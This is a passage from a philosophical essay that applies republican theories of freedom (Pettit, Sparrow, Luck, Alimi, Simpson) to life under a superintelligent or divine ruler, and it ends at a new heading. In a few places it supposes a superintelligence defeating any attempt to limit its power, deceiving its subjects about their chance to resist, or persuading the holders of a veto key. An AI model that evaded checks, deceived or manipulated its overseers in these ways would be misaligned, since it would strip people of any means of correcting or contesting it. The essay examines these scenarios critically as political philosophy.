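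Pettit's argument has its own weakness, because its two steps are less alike than he suggests. The prisoner's door stays locked when he stops wanting to leave, but the door opens when the bully softens. Someone who agrees with Berlin can therefore deny that the prisoner has gained freedom, since nothing outside him has changed, and accept that the bully's victim has, since the door is now open. To reject both gains for the same reason, we would already have to believe that a door isn't really open if someone could close it, which is what Pettit was trying to show.

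Pettit also makes a more modest argument in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. He allows that his own theory, Berlin's and Hobbes's all more or less fit the ordinary meaning of "freedom". He prefers his own because it makes freedom more demanding, and so does more to explain why freedom matters and what it requires of a state. If he is right, people can call the ruler's subjects either free or unfree without giving the word a new meaning.

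The argument about flattery also depends on how the ruler responds to praise. If it is kinder to those who praise it, its subjects are in Ernest's position, and both sides can agree that the subjects have lost some freedom. If it treats them the same whether they praise it or curse it, they have no reason to flatter it. Pettit would still call them unfree, but he would have to rely on the example of the kindly master instead of the argument about flattery.

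### Sparrow's argument against a friendly superintelligence

Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Sparrow addresses people who worry about the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to ensure that such a machine would remain sympathetic to humanity. He thinks we would still be enslaved even if we solved it.

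Luck, who goes on to defend being ruled by the right kind of agent, explains why the argument matters with a comparison to flying. People board planes despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they wouldn't need to know the odds of a crash to stay at home. Sparrow's target is likewise the best outcome that people hope for from superintelligence. His argument, which Luck also sets out in steps, runs roughly like this:

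1. People are free only if nobody dominates them, which means that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. A superintelligence would have the capacity to interfere in our choices.
3. Even if it was friendly, we couldn't check its use of that capacity, so the capacity would be arbitrary.
4. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate us, and we would be unfree.
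5. We should want to be free.
6. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first premise is Pettit's theory. Someone who thinks the giant's neighbours are free will reject it, and Sparrow doesn't say much to persuade them. He suspects that negative liberty appeals to writers on friendly AI partly because they take money from organisations that already have a lot of power over others. That may explain why they hold the view, but it isn't a reason to think the view is false.

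Sparrow takes the second premise from the people he is arguing against. They worry about whether a superintelligence would be friendly because they expect it to be able to defeat any attempt to limit its power. They would have much less to worry about if they were wrong about that. But if they are right, the machine would refrain from "eating" us (Sparrow's deliberately crude shorthand for the danger) only because it didn't want to.

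The argument depends mostly on its third premise. One objection is that a friendly machine would interfere only in our interests, so its interference wouldn't be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with liberty, he says, only when it is "hostage to reason". By this he means that a government must justify what it does in terms its citizens accept, and that they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it.

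A friendly superintelligence could meet the first half of this requirement by asking people what they want, following their debates and carrying out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, which he draws from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But the machine would do this only because it chose to. In terms of Pettit's example, we would have given it the key to the cupboard with careful instructions but no way to get the key back.

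A human government can meet the requirement that its citizens be able to overthrow it, even though few unarmed populations could defeat a modern army. Armies, police forces and tax offices consist of people, and governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds or officials stopped turning up to work. Even a harsh human government therefore depends on the cooperation of many of the people it rules. The ruler in this case doesn't, so its subjects lack a check that people have had under most tyrants.

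The one exception Sparrow might allow, a machine designed so that it could not want to turn against us, requires separate treatment.

### Whether the subjects would be pets

Sparrow argues that, if the premises are right, we would be like the machine's pets. He supports the comparison with the eyeball test. We couldn't meet a superintelligence as equals, he says, because we wouldn't be its equals, and looking into its surveillance cameras is unlikely to reassure us. Like dogs and cats, which work to please the people who feed them, we would have an incentive to pander to the machine. We might live in fear of it, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

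People adjust their behaviour to powers that haven't yet interfered with them. In an example from *Digital Domination*, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear across his devices and spoil the surprise. Sparrow adds that many women and employees will recognise the effort of anticipating what a more powerful person wants.

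These effects are much more likely under some rulers than others, though. A woman with a volatile husband watches his moods because they affect what he does. Subjects who have never seen the ruler respond to anybody's behaviour would have nothing to watch, and might think about the ruler as rarely as most people think about asteroids. Sparrow anticipates this and says that even without fear, we would know that we survived only because the machine allowed it. But he also describes the eyeball test as showing whether people feel dominated, which he treats as a fairly reliable sign of whether they are. On that version, contented subjects would be evidence against his conclusion. Pettit's version, which is about reasons and not feelings, suits Sparrow's argument better.

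Sparrow also moves too quickly from unequal minds to unequal standing. Pettit's citizens can differ greatly in wealth and influence and still look one another in the eye, and it seems they could differ greatly in intelligence too. A brilliant neighbour doesn't dominate anybody just by being brilliant. The machine would dominate us because its intelligence would give it power we couldn't check. If it had the same intelligence without that power, Pettit's theory would give us no complaint against it. Someone who felt that being so outclassed was bad in itself might have a complaint about inferiority, which Niko Kolodny thinks is the more basic complaint.

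### What follows for AI research

Sparrow concludes that a concern for human freedom gives us strong reason to halt any AI research that might lead to superintelligence. He calls worrying about how to make AI friendly a distraction. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become a machine's pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular, and that we should regard the prospect as a "threat rather than promise". So the sixth step of the argument is less absolute than it looks, because other reasons could in principle outweigh the concern for freedom.

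Some of what Sparrow wrote about the prospects for superintelligence is out of date. In 2022 and 2023, he wrote that many computer scientists thought the discussion silly and that he struggled to form an opinion himself. By 2026, as Rost notes, the leaders of major AI laboratories were projecting superintelligence within years, and Britain's House of Lords had debated a moratorium on it. These changes make Sparrow's argument more pressing but not stronger, because it was always conditional on a real risk of superintelligence.

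One objection to the argument predates Sparrow's paper. *Digital Domination* describes Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's 2022 argument that government by algorithm could reduce domination. They argued that an algorithm has no will, so nobody who is subject to it is subject to another's will. It also leaves officials less discretion and doesn't have their moods. Sparks and Jayaram added that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm may just transmit the will of the people who made it.

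This may be a fair defence of a program that applies fixed rules, but it is little help with the kind of superintelligence Sparrow has in mind, which would have goals and choose how to pursue them. It doesn't apply to the ruler at all, since the ruler is by definition a mind that decides what to do about its subjects. Even if a machine couldn't have a will, anyone who controlled it might dominate everyone else.

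Rost agrees with Sparrow that a superintelligent governor would dominate the people it governed, and he extends the claim to a much milder arrangement, in which a constitution restricts the machine to one domain, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the machine is at least trying to do its job. He still thinks it would have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere, because a formal right to override it is of little use to people who can't exercise that right in practice.

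However, Rost is less sure than Sparrow that Pettit's theory is adequate for such a case. He thinks that, like other theories of government, it assumes rulers and ruled have roughly equal minds. When a human institution dominates people, republicans can recommend closer oversight, a narrower mandate or new officials. Rost thinks these remedies don't address the problem when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. He concludes that the theory doesn't explain what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of something that far outperforms them, and that answering this will take new theoretical work.

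Rost's doubt damages Sparrow's conclusion less than it might seem to, because we can be fairly sure that the subjects don't control their ruler even if we can't say what controlling it would involve. But it does affect what their complaint could achieve. The wife of the reluctant husband can ask for a change in the marriage laws, which would free her without making him weaker or less intelligent. If no institution could do the same for the ruler's subjects, only a change in the ruler's abilities or their own would free them. Sparrow's remedy, not building such a machine, would not help people who already live under one.

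## Whether a perfectly good ruler leaves its subjects free

Other people, such as a judge or a crowd outside the palace, usually protect us from someone powerful. A ruler that could not want to harm its subjects might protect them equally well by its character alone. Sparrow admits that such a ruler strains republican intuitions, but thinks character could protect people this way only in a machine designed so that it could not want to harm them. A machine that merely never wanted to destroy us would not be enough, because it could still do so if it wanted to.

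Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a character into a superintelligence, but the case supposes that the ruler has it. He also worries that a machine with fixed motives might be stuck with a mistaken idea of what is good for us. That worry still matters here, since a ruler incapable of wanting to harm its subjects might harm them by mistake.

Sparrow's test also fails to distinguish between the two machines. They are equally strong, so "If it wanted to destroy us, it could" is true of both. If that is enough to make us unfree, then making a machine unable to want to destroy us doesn't make us free. Otherwise, Sparrow needs another reason for saying that the first machine dominates us.

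### Being able to do what one cannot want to do

Philosophers of religion have a version of this problem, because many believers hold that God is all-powerful and also incapable of doing wrong. In *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, Wes Morriston argues that nobody has the power to do something unless it is possible that they do it. He concludes that a God who is good by necessity lacks the power to do evil and so isn't all-powerful. Mawson (2005), in *Freedom, human and divine*, replies that being unable to fall short of perfect goodness doesn't diminish God's power, although it would diminish ours.

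If Morriston is right about power, a ruler that could not want to harm its subjects lacks the power to harm them deliberately, however strong it is, so its power is diminished. If Mawson thought of the ruler as he thinks of God, he would describe it differently, but the subjects would be just as safe, because deliberate harm is impossible on both accounts.

In ordinary speech, "he could do it" can mean that he has the power to do it or that he might actually do it. A strong man could crush his baby daughter's hand in the first sense but not the second. The kindly slave-owner could sell his slave in both senses, since the law lets him and he might one day want to. So we can't tell from our judgement that the slave is unfree which sense matters for freedom. People who think the master's strength and legal rights are enough to make the slave unfree will also call the perfectly good ruler's subjects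 unfree, while those who think the slave is unfree because his master might change will not.

Sparrow also doubts whether something that cannot form certain desires would be an agent at all. If it were not an agent, it couldn't dominate anyone, because only agents dominate. Living under it would be more like living under a volcano that never erupts. So this doubt can't support the claim that the subjects are unfree.

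Luck thinks the doubt goes too far. He hopes his readers are incapable of genuinely wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and this doesn't stop them from being agents. He allows that friendliness might rule out a much larger set of desires. But a perfectly good and rational God could have no immoral or irrational desires, and people don't usually conclude that God is not an agent.

According to Senor's *Defending Divine Freedom*, William Rowe argues that a God who was essentially all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good could not have created the world freely. Rowe adds that we would have no reason to thank a God whose acts weren't free. But Thomas Talbott argues in *God, Freedom, and Human Agency* that a God incapable of wrong would be the freest of all beings. Luck doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because even if Rowe is right, a God who made a world because it was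 good to do so acted for a reason, and that seems enough to make him an agent.

### Luck's parallel with God

Luck uses God mainly to test Sparrow's argument. If we should want to be free, and therefore shouldn't want anything to dominate us, it seems we shouldn't want God to exist. Luck calls anyone who accepts this conclusion an anti-theist, whether or not they believe in God.

To avoid relying on any particular scripture, Luck borrows a conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. This God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, meaning that nothing irrational influences what he does. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, because he would always know which action was best and nothing would draw him towards another.

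Luck finds that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to this God too. Pettit says that anyone who puts his own interpretation of your interests above yours dominates you. God would do this, so he would dominate us despite his benevolence, even if his interpretation was better. He might consult us before acting, but we couldn't overthrow him, and we would be even less able to look him in the eye as an equal than we would a machine.

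Luck also cites Pettit's 1997 remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he recommended. Luck takes this as a sign that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's. The evidence is weak because, as Luck acknowledges, Pettit may only have been emphasising how hard humans find it to handle power.

The parallel will trouble people who found Sparrow persuasive and hope that God exists, but not those who are happy to be anti-theists. Even the first group could accept all of Sparrow's reasons and hold that God's existence is bad in one respect and wonderful in others. Sparrow allows that spectacular benefits might justify becoming a machine's pets, and believers expect such benefits from God.

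Luck's own solution is to deny that we should want to be completely free. This concerns how much freedom is worth having, not whether God's subjects have it. He still thinks that a God or a machine that could rightly override us would reduce our freedom.

### Job's complaint

Toni Alimi argues in *Divine domination* (2025) that the relationship between God and humans is unjust, because God dominates humans and relationships of domination are unjust. The argument targets classical theism, which holds that God is a personal being who is all-powerful, present everywhere, sovereign over the universe and dependent on nothing else.

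Alimi finds the complaint in the Book of Job. To settle a bet with Satan, God lets Satan kill the virtuous Job's ten children, destroy Job's property and cover his body with sores. Job never learns about the bet, and his friends assume that God is punishing him for something. In the ninth chapter, Job protests that he is serving his sentence before anyone has told him the charge, that his accuser is also his judge, and that no higher authority can hear an appeal. If a human official were both prosecutor and judge, Job might at least fight or run away.

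On Alimi's reading, God's goodness may make Job's position worse. A pious man can't in good conscience accuse a perfectly good being of injustice, so he loses protest as a means of resistance. He also can't easily prove his innocence, because nobody looks innocent beside God. Even complaining may count against him, and his friends say it does.

Alimi then applies three tests that Pettit has offered for recognising domination:

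- **Can the weaker party contest what the stronger does?** Slaves in Haiti overthrew their masters, and tens of thousands of people escaped slavery in the United States on the Underground Railroad. Nobody can overthrow God or get out of his reach. The philosopher Peter Geach wrote that no creature can compete with God in power, "even unsuccessfully".
- **Is the domination common knowledge?** Anyone who pays close attention to such a relationship, including the people in it, should be able to recognise it. God repeatedly calls Job his slave, and the names Abdullah, Obadiah and Theodoulos all mean "slave of God".
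- **Can the weaker party look the stronger in the eye?** Augustine pictured the whole human race under God's whip, with nothing to do but cry for mercy.

The failure of contest is the strongest evidence. The names and sermons show how believers speak, and someone who calls herself God's slave may be expressing devotion rather than describing God's power over her. The common-knowledge test also gives the wrong result for a ruler that nobody has noticed, since such a ruler could still dominate its subjects. Alimi uses the tests only to confirm what the definition already implies, which is that God can interfere with anyone at will and with impunity.

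Alimi supports the second premise with the example of slavery, which nearly everyone who writes about domination treats as its clearest case. Alimi rejects the suggestions that God might be more like a parent, or so far above us that he is entitled to rule. These arguments mostly concern whether God's power is just. A believer could reject the second premise and still accept that God dominates people, and Pettit would then say that they are unfree. A defender of God has to reject the first premise to show that people are free.

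### The objection from benevolence

Alimi sets out an objection that might do this. It uses the idea of being "perfectly robustly" benevolent, which means being benevolent in a way that could not fail:

1. God is perfectly robustly benevolent.
2. Benevolence includes a commitment not to interfere arbitrarily with someone against her interests.
3. If God has a quality perfectly robustly, he cannot act against the commitments that come with it.
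4. So God cannot interfere arbitrarily with anyone against her interests.

Republicans normally answer that only outside checks on a ruler can prevent domination. Alimi agrees, but sees why that answer may not be enough. Domination seems unjust partly because it exposes people to risk. If God poses no risk, either he doesn't dominate us or his domination may be harmless.

Alimi accepts the first step for the sake of argument and denies that the second and third are both true. If God is perfectly benevolent, we can infer that he will act benevolently, but not what he will do, because that depends on reasons we may be unable to grasp, as God tells Job. For all we know, benevolence sometimes requires him to act against a particular person's interests.

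Conflicts between people make this easier to see. Alimi imagines living with two young children, Jack and Diane, in a place without laws. Both have a legitimate interest in something scarce that they can't share, and Diane, who is stronger, grabs it. A parent who loves Diane might still take it from her and give it to Jack, against her interests, and God has many more children to consider.

This creates a difficulty for believers who have an answer to the problem of evil, the question of why a good God would allow suffering. Some say that God allows one person to suffer for a greater good, which may be somebody else's. Others, known as sceptical theists, say that his reasons are beyond us. Alimi observes that the more convincing we find these answers, the less God's goodness can reassure anyone about her own life. The New Testament's Epistle of James warns merchants planning a year's business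 in another town to add "If the Lord wishes" to their plans.

A ruler that acts rarely and for its subjects' good is in much the same position. If it stops a marriage for reasons the couple can't follow, they can't tell from its benevolence whether they or somebody else will benefit. Nor can they prove it wrong by showing that they are miserable, since it may have expected that. Alimi's answer succeeds against such a ruler, because it can have goodwill towards everybody without promising that any particular person will benefit.

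### A ruler that never overrides anyone

But goodwill could include such a promise. Suppose the ruler cares about its subjects' choices as well as their welfare, and could not want to override anyone, even for that person's own good or someone else's. The second step of the objection is then true of this ruler by stipulation. Alimi's appeal to hidden reasons does not apply to this ruler, because its reasons, whatever they are, never lead it to interfere. If its subjects know that it has this character, they can know what it would do without understanding its idea of the good.

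The guarantee comes at a price, as a comparison with weaker guarantees shows.

| The ruler could not want to | Could it stop a marriage it thinks unwise? | Could it take from Diane to give to Jack? | Could it stop a murderer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| be cruel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| act against any subject's interests | Yes, if it thinks the marriage bad for both | No, if Diane is worse off as a result | Only if being stopped is in the murderer's interests too |
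| override anyone's choices | No | No | No, though it could warn the victim |

Alimi's answer counts against every ruler except the last, which does not use force to stop wars or murders. That ruler could offer advice and treat the wounded, but people who hope for a good ruler usually want more than this.

An obvious amendment is to let the ruler override only people who are about to override somebody else. It could then stop murderers without interfering in marriages. But it would have to decide what counts as overriding somebody. If a farmer diverts a stream and his neighbour's crops die, the neighbour will say that the farmer has taken away his choices, and the farmer will say that he was using his own land. A court could settle this by rules that both could read and perhaps get changed, whereas the ruler would use its own judgement, which neither could contest. Alimi's worry therefore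 still partly applies to every exception of this kind.

If the promise is absolute, the ruler would never prevent its subjects from doing anything they might try to do, so on the pure negative view they are as free as they would be without the ruler. They may be less free than they could be, because other subjects can still interfere with them and the ruler won't stop that interference.

The question is harder for republicans. Pettit says that if someone has the power to hinder my choice should he want to, he has standby control over it, and I do as I wish only because he allows me to. This seems to fit the ruler, which could easily stop anything its subjects do. But permission normally implies that someone might have refused it. A doorkeeper who is incapable of wanting to shut the door doesn't let people through in the way an ordinary doorkeeper does.

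Pettit's free Roman needed the law's protection because other people's wishes might be hostile, and might change. If a ruler cannot have a hostile wish, its subjects' choices are secure whatever it wishes. A republican might reply that character can never replace law, but it is hard to see what a law against such a ruler would add to its subjects' freedom. It might add something to their dignity, but a lack of dignity would be a different complaint from a lack of freedom.

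So a ruler's character can substitute for an outside check, but only if it rules out overriding people as well as harming them and could not have been different. Swinburne's God doesn't clearly qualify. He always does what is best, so he will sometimes override people unless it is always best to leave them alone.

The subjects would also find it very hard to learn that their ruler had this character, since a ruler that merely chose never to interfere would have the same record. If people can be dominated without knowing it, as Pettit thinks, they should also be able to be free without knowing it. Yet people who can't tell the two rulers apart might well have good reason for fear, and so fail his eyeball test. They could then be free by his definition but unfree by his test. It would be more consistent to say that they are free but can't be sure of it, which is a serious misfortune of another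 kind.

### Replies from theologians

Alimi mentions two other ways believers can resist the claim that God dominates us. They can deny that God has a will, or deny that he is very powerful. Theologians have defended positions close to both.

*Liberating God* (Hewitt 2024), written before Alimi's article appeared, defends a form of classical theism that stresses how little we can say about God. Hewitt's God is the reason anything exists, not one person among others, and doesn't have emotions or respond to what creatures do. If an act is entirely mine, it can't also be entirely yours, but Hewitt holds that God and creatures don't compete in this way to be the cause of an act. On his view, when Moses led the Israelites out of Egypt, the act was wholly Moses's and also wholly God's, because God causes things at a different level and acts through free human acts.

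Herbert McCabe, a Dominican theologian on whom Hewitt draws, makes a similar argument in *God II Freedom*. He thinks it idolatrous to picture God as an inhabitant of the universe who interferes with some creatures and leaves others alone. He argues that since God is the source of everything that exists, God must also be the source of our free actions, so our freedom can't consist in being independent of him.

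This is a reply to the charge of interference, because a being who makes my free act exist doesn't obstruct it the way a rival would. It is less clearly a reply to the charge of domination, because my choices now depend on God more completely than a slave's depend on his master. Hewitt and McCabe would say the comparison with a master fails, since a master is one more person in the world and God isn't. If they are right about God, the problem Alimi describes may not arise for God. But it still arises for the ruler, which is an agent in the same world as its subjects and can, for example, stop a couple from marrying.

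Other theologians keep a God who acts on the world but reduce his power over it. According to *Three Types of Divine Power*, process theologians think that genuine freedom requires complete immunity from divine control, and that it makes no sense for one being to hold all the power in a universe that contains other real things. This answer to Alimi accepts that unlimited power and human freedom conflict, so it helps the ruler's subjects only if the ruler is weaker than we have supposed.

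Some thinkers within traditional religion share this worry. *Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025), a conference paper, identifies a line of Calvinist thinkers eager to remove domination from theology. Alimi doesn't offer the argument as a refutation of theism and ends by suggesting that God might cede some control to humans. That would still rely on an outside check rather than on trust in God's character.

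### Power in plain view

A different worry is how people are affected by knowing that they live under a supreme power. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant asked what would follow if we could prove that God existed and that our souls were immortal. He thought we would behave better, but that our good behaviour would have no moral worth.

Shaul (2024), in *Kant on the 'Wise Adaptation' of Our Cognitive Faculties*, reconstructs Kant's argument. If we knew that God and the immortal soul existed, we would know that God would reward virtue and punish vice. Hope and fear would always be enough to make us do the right thing. We would never feel our desires pulling against our duty, so our reason would never gain the strength to resist them, and we would never act from duty. For Kant, only acts done from duty have moral worth. He compared people in this condition to puppets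 in a show, where "everything would gesticulate well but there would be no life in the figures".

Kant's comparison of people to puppets concerns freedom of the will more than social freedom. Nobody need stop these people from doing anything, but fear and hope would determine what they do.

The philosopher Eric Watkins objects that children begin by behaving well for the sake of rewards and later learn to do so because it is right. He adds that, on Kant's own view, we can always act from duty, whatever else we want. Tyler Paytas and Jens Timmermann defend Kant by arguing that we discover this ability only when duty and desire conflict. In Kant's example, a man who must choose between giving false evidence and being hanged realises that he could refuse to lie, whether or not he would. If knowledge of God removed all such conflicts, we would never discover that we have this ability.

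Shaul leaves open whether the argument succeeds, but he suggests that certainty about God might change people's behavior less than Kant expected. Plenty of people who believe in God do wrong anyway, and people often sacrifice their long-term interests for something they want now.

Michael Murray, a contemporary philosopher, uses a similar argument to explain why God doesn't make his existence obvious. Lovering (2004), in *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance*, sets out Murray's view before criticising it. Murray thinks we need to be able to choose freely between good and evil to be responsible for our own characters. If God made his existence obvious, at least some people would lose that ability, because the incentive to obey would be overwhelming. They would be like someone handing over his money at gunpoint, who has other options but none he could reasonably take.

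In a lecture, Spiegel lists the factors that Murray thinks determine how coercive a threat is, including how bad the threatened harm would be, how likely it is, how soon it would come and how clear the threat is. People also differ in wantonness, their readiness to disregard their own welfare when someone threatens their freedom. By staying hidden, God makes the threat of hell less clear without making hell less terrible.

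The ruler could inflict terrible harm, and its subjects might see it plainly. But it threatens nobody, and if a perfectly good ruler never punished anyone, its subjects would have no reason to expect punishment. Kant and Murray both rely on rewards and punishments that people know about, so neither has shown that seeing great power is enough to destroy moral choice.

Goodness alone doesn't remove the problem. The people Kant imagines expect punishment because they know that God is perfectly just. If the ruler's idea of goodness included giving wrongdoers what they deserve, subjects who saw its character clearly would be afraid. The ruler would also be making a credible threat, which is interference by Pettit's definition.

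A ruler may limit its subjects' freedom in two ways even if it never threatens them. First, Murray thinks overpowering offers can be coercive, as threats can. If a ruler could cure any disease, a dying woman might start behaving as she thinks it would like, even if it had promised her nothing. The ruler could prevent this by helping good and bad people alike, provided its subjects knew that it did. Second, if a ruler visibly stopped every murder, nobody would have a real choice about whether to murder, and Murray thinks we need choices of that kind to form our characters. Most people would probably accept losing that choice, but they might feel differently if the ruler also blocked every lie.

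A ruler concerned about all this might hide. Lovering argues that hiding also does moral harm. Some people who see no sign of God conclude, through no fault of their own, that nothing is right or wrong. They can't then set out to do good or evil, so they lose the chance to form a moral character, just as they would if God coerced them.

Hiding could also reduce the subjects' social freedom. If a hidden ruler would block any attempt to organise against it but deceives people into thinking they could succeed, it misrepresents one of their options, which Pettit counts as interference. A ruler that would never override anyone could hide without misleading its subjects about what they can do, but they could not ask it for help or object to its presence.

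## Exit, veto, rival powers and self-binding as limits on the ruler

Subjects who rely on their ruler's good character have no protection if they have misjudged it. A check, such as an independent court or an army of their own, would protect them whatever the ruler's character. Republicans think people need checks to be free, so they have to say how strong those checks must be. If the standard is so high that no human society has met it, the ruler's subjects may be no less free than anyone else.

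*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) argues that Pettit's standard is that high. Pettit thinks citizens escape domination by the state because they could resist it by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, revolting. But a people strong enough to bring down a government is also strong enough to crush any one of its members. Each citizen is therefore at the mercy of either the state or, if the people are strong enough to resist it, the people.

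Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No single master can interfere with him, but any two together can. Suppose one wants to and the other two refuse. The slave depends on both of them, because if either changed her mind, she and the hostile master could interfere with him. Now suppose the hostile master also becomes kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, since he lives as he likes only by the masters' joint permission and would still be wise to flatter them. Only one master's wishes have changed, and republicans hold that freedom can't depend on a master's wishes.

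Simpson's realistic version concerns a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, mobs in rural India lynched people for this. Suppose all the villagers have sincerely given up their belief in caste, and he now draws water without thinking about danger. Only their convictions protect him, and Pettit denies that a powerful person's moral convictions are a check on that person's power. Simpson concludes that people would dominate one another even in a society of saints.

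Pettit could reply that only a single will can dominate, whether it belongs to a person or to an organised body such as a company. Niko Kolodny suggested, but did not endorse, testing for this by whether the interference would happen if one agent decided to interfere while everybody else's intentions stayed the same. No villager could interfere alone, so by this test none dominates the Dalit. But no citizen could carry out a revolution alone either, so by the same test the people have no power over the government. Simpson thinks the test leaves out powers that people hold jointly. For example, holidaymakers on a beach have the power to save a drowning swimmer by forming a chain, even before they have joined hands.

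Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that people who might act together are not always able to. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her if they acted together. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it unless each knew what the other wanted and both knew of a plan, and in a decent society neither could safely raise the subject. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that if one of them ordered a black customer out, the rest would back him up, so they dominated that customer even if nobody said a word to him.

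Lovett and Pettit add that the civic groups and shared norms that help citizens resist a government also make it harder to gang up on a neighbour, because anyone who proposed it would meet opposition. This is a good answer for healthy democracies, but it makes freedom depend on what people believe about one another, and those beliefs can change quickly.

Even if Simpson's argument succeeds, the ruler's subjects differ from ordinary citizens because their ruler is at nobody's mercy. Simpson quotes Hobbes's remark that the weakest person has strength enough to kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others, which puts all humans at one another's mercy. Simpson notes that kings and generals are exposed to this too.

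But Simpson concludes that our freedom must be compatible with relying on others' virtue, since no institution can protect us from every possible combination of other people. If he is right, a ruler with firm enough principles might leave its subjects free without any check.

### How costly interference has to be

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, distinguish a strong republican standard of freedom from a moderate one. The strong standard requires protection against anything a powerful person could conceivably want. By that standard, you are unfree to go out if your housemate could conceivably want to keep you indoors so badly that he would go to prison for it. Ingham and Lovett reject the strong standard because nobody could meet it.

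Suppose it became common knowledge that your housemate is not the sort of person who would hold you captive, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on. If nobody would then behave differently, the moderate standard lets us ignore the possibility that he is that sort of person. Usually nobody would, because the threat of prison already makes people act as though housemates don't hold one another captive. Moen takes the moderate standard to require common knowledge that interference would have consequences no one is willing to accept.

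A slave-owner can interfere with his slave with almost no effort. In Ingham and Lovett's example, he has to get up from his chair, cross a hot lawn and give his foreman an order. If everyone knew that he would never bother, his slave could stop trying to stay on his good side. Because that knowledge would change her behaviour, we can't ignore the possibility that he will interfere, and he dominates her even if he never does.

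In their model, someone interferes when he values stopping another person at least as much as it costs him. If a fine raises the cost from 1 to 100, someone who values stopping the other person at 20 will no longer interfere. The ruler's cost is close to zero and no human law could raise it, so even a slight preference for interfering would be enough. To meet the moderate standard, a check would have to impose a high cost on the ruler for interfering.

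Oddly, though, subjects would count as free under the moderate standard even if nothing restrained the ruler, as long as they had stopped thinking about it so completely that a guarantee of non-interference would not change what they did. The neighbours of Kramer's gentle giant might count as free for the same reason.

Such indifference would have to be very widespread. Ingham and Lovett describe a wife who is certain that her husband would never use his legal power to stop her working. Employers are less certain, so they don't recruit her, and she doesn't train. Among millions of subjects, somebody probably holds back from something because of what the ruler might do, or because of what others think it might do. By that standard, the subjects would then be dominated, but only because of how they behave.

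### Who has to hold the check

Republicans also disagree about whether the subjects must control the check themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Pettit holds that the people affected by a power must control it, directly or indirectly. Frank Lovett holds that it is enough if effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably control it.

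Imagine a colony whose people have no vote. A published charter limits what the imperial governor may do, and judges in the imperial capital always enforce it. On Lovett's view, the governor doesn't dominate the colonists in matters the charter covers, but on Pettit's view he does, because the colonists have no say in the charter or its enforcement.

Lovett's position is more promising for the ruler's subjects, who are unlikely to control much themselves. But a rule can be known and effective and still be terrible. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) gives the example of a rule that requires a school to expel minority students. Lovett can call the rule unfair, but he has to say that it prevents domination, which the paper argues gives it far too much credit. The paper prefers Pettit's early definition, on which power is arbitrary unless it is forced to track people's interests.

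In *Freedom in the Well-Ordered Republic* (2025), Pettit objects that Lovett concentrates on whether people's choices are free and neglects whether people count equally as free persons. Human laws may reliably protect elephants in a well-run reserve from hunters, for example, but this doesn't give the elephants any standing among the humans who make the laws.

### Leaving

In a perfectly competitive labour market, a worker has little to fear from a bossy employer. Ingham and Lovett explain that he wouldn't try to dictate how she dressed, for example, because he knows she could leave for an equally good job. Real workers have to search for jobs and may find few, so many employers do dominate their staff.

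An employer restrains himself because he would lose something if the worker left. The ruler doesn't need its subjects, so the prospect of their leaving gives it no reason to treat them better. Leaving might free the people who go, but it would do nothing for those who are too old to travel or can't bear to leave their families.

Those who left would also need somewhere to go beyond the ruler's reach. People have escaped human governments by crossing mountains and oceans because pursuit was slow and expensive. To escape a far more capable mind, they would have to cross a barrier that it couldn't, and such a barrier is hard to think of. More probably, they would get away because the ruler let them go. They would then still be within its power, and another ruler might already control the place they reached.

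### A veto

A veto would let subjects refuse the ruler's proposals without having to leave. To use it, they would have to hear about each decision in time and understand it well enough to judge it. Moen argues that stronger protection against those in power demands more political engagement from citizens. Monitoring a parliament is already tiring, and a far more capable ruler might make vastly more decisions in the same time.

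The ruler would also have to be unable to ignore a refusal. *What is arbitrary power?* raises this problem with Pettit's own examples of control. The friend with the key to the alcohol cupboard follows the instructions she was given because she values the friendship, and a government obeys its citizens because it fears a revolt. If she stopped valuing the friendship, or the government thought its citizens too timid to rebel, the control would disappear. The ruler has no reason to fear a revolt, and if it respects vetoes only out of regard for its subjects, they are again relying on its character.

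A veto would therefore work only if the ruler needed something its subjects held in order to act. Simpson mentions a nuclear strike that requires three officials to turn their keys at the same moment. The subjects would need a key that the ruler couldn't copy, steal or do without. Even then, the ruler might persuade them to turn it, since it would understand them much better than they understood it.

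Even a veto that worked perfectly would raise the question of who should hold it. If every subject could veto anything done to them, the ruler could never stop a murderer. If a majority held the veto, the ruler and the majority together could do anything to everyone else. Lovett and Pettit reply to Simpson that a majority usually finds it hard to organise an attack on one person. That reply is less reassuring here, because with such a ruler at its service, the majority would only have to agree to the attack.

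### Several rulers that restrain one another

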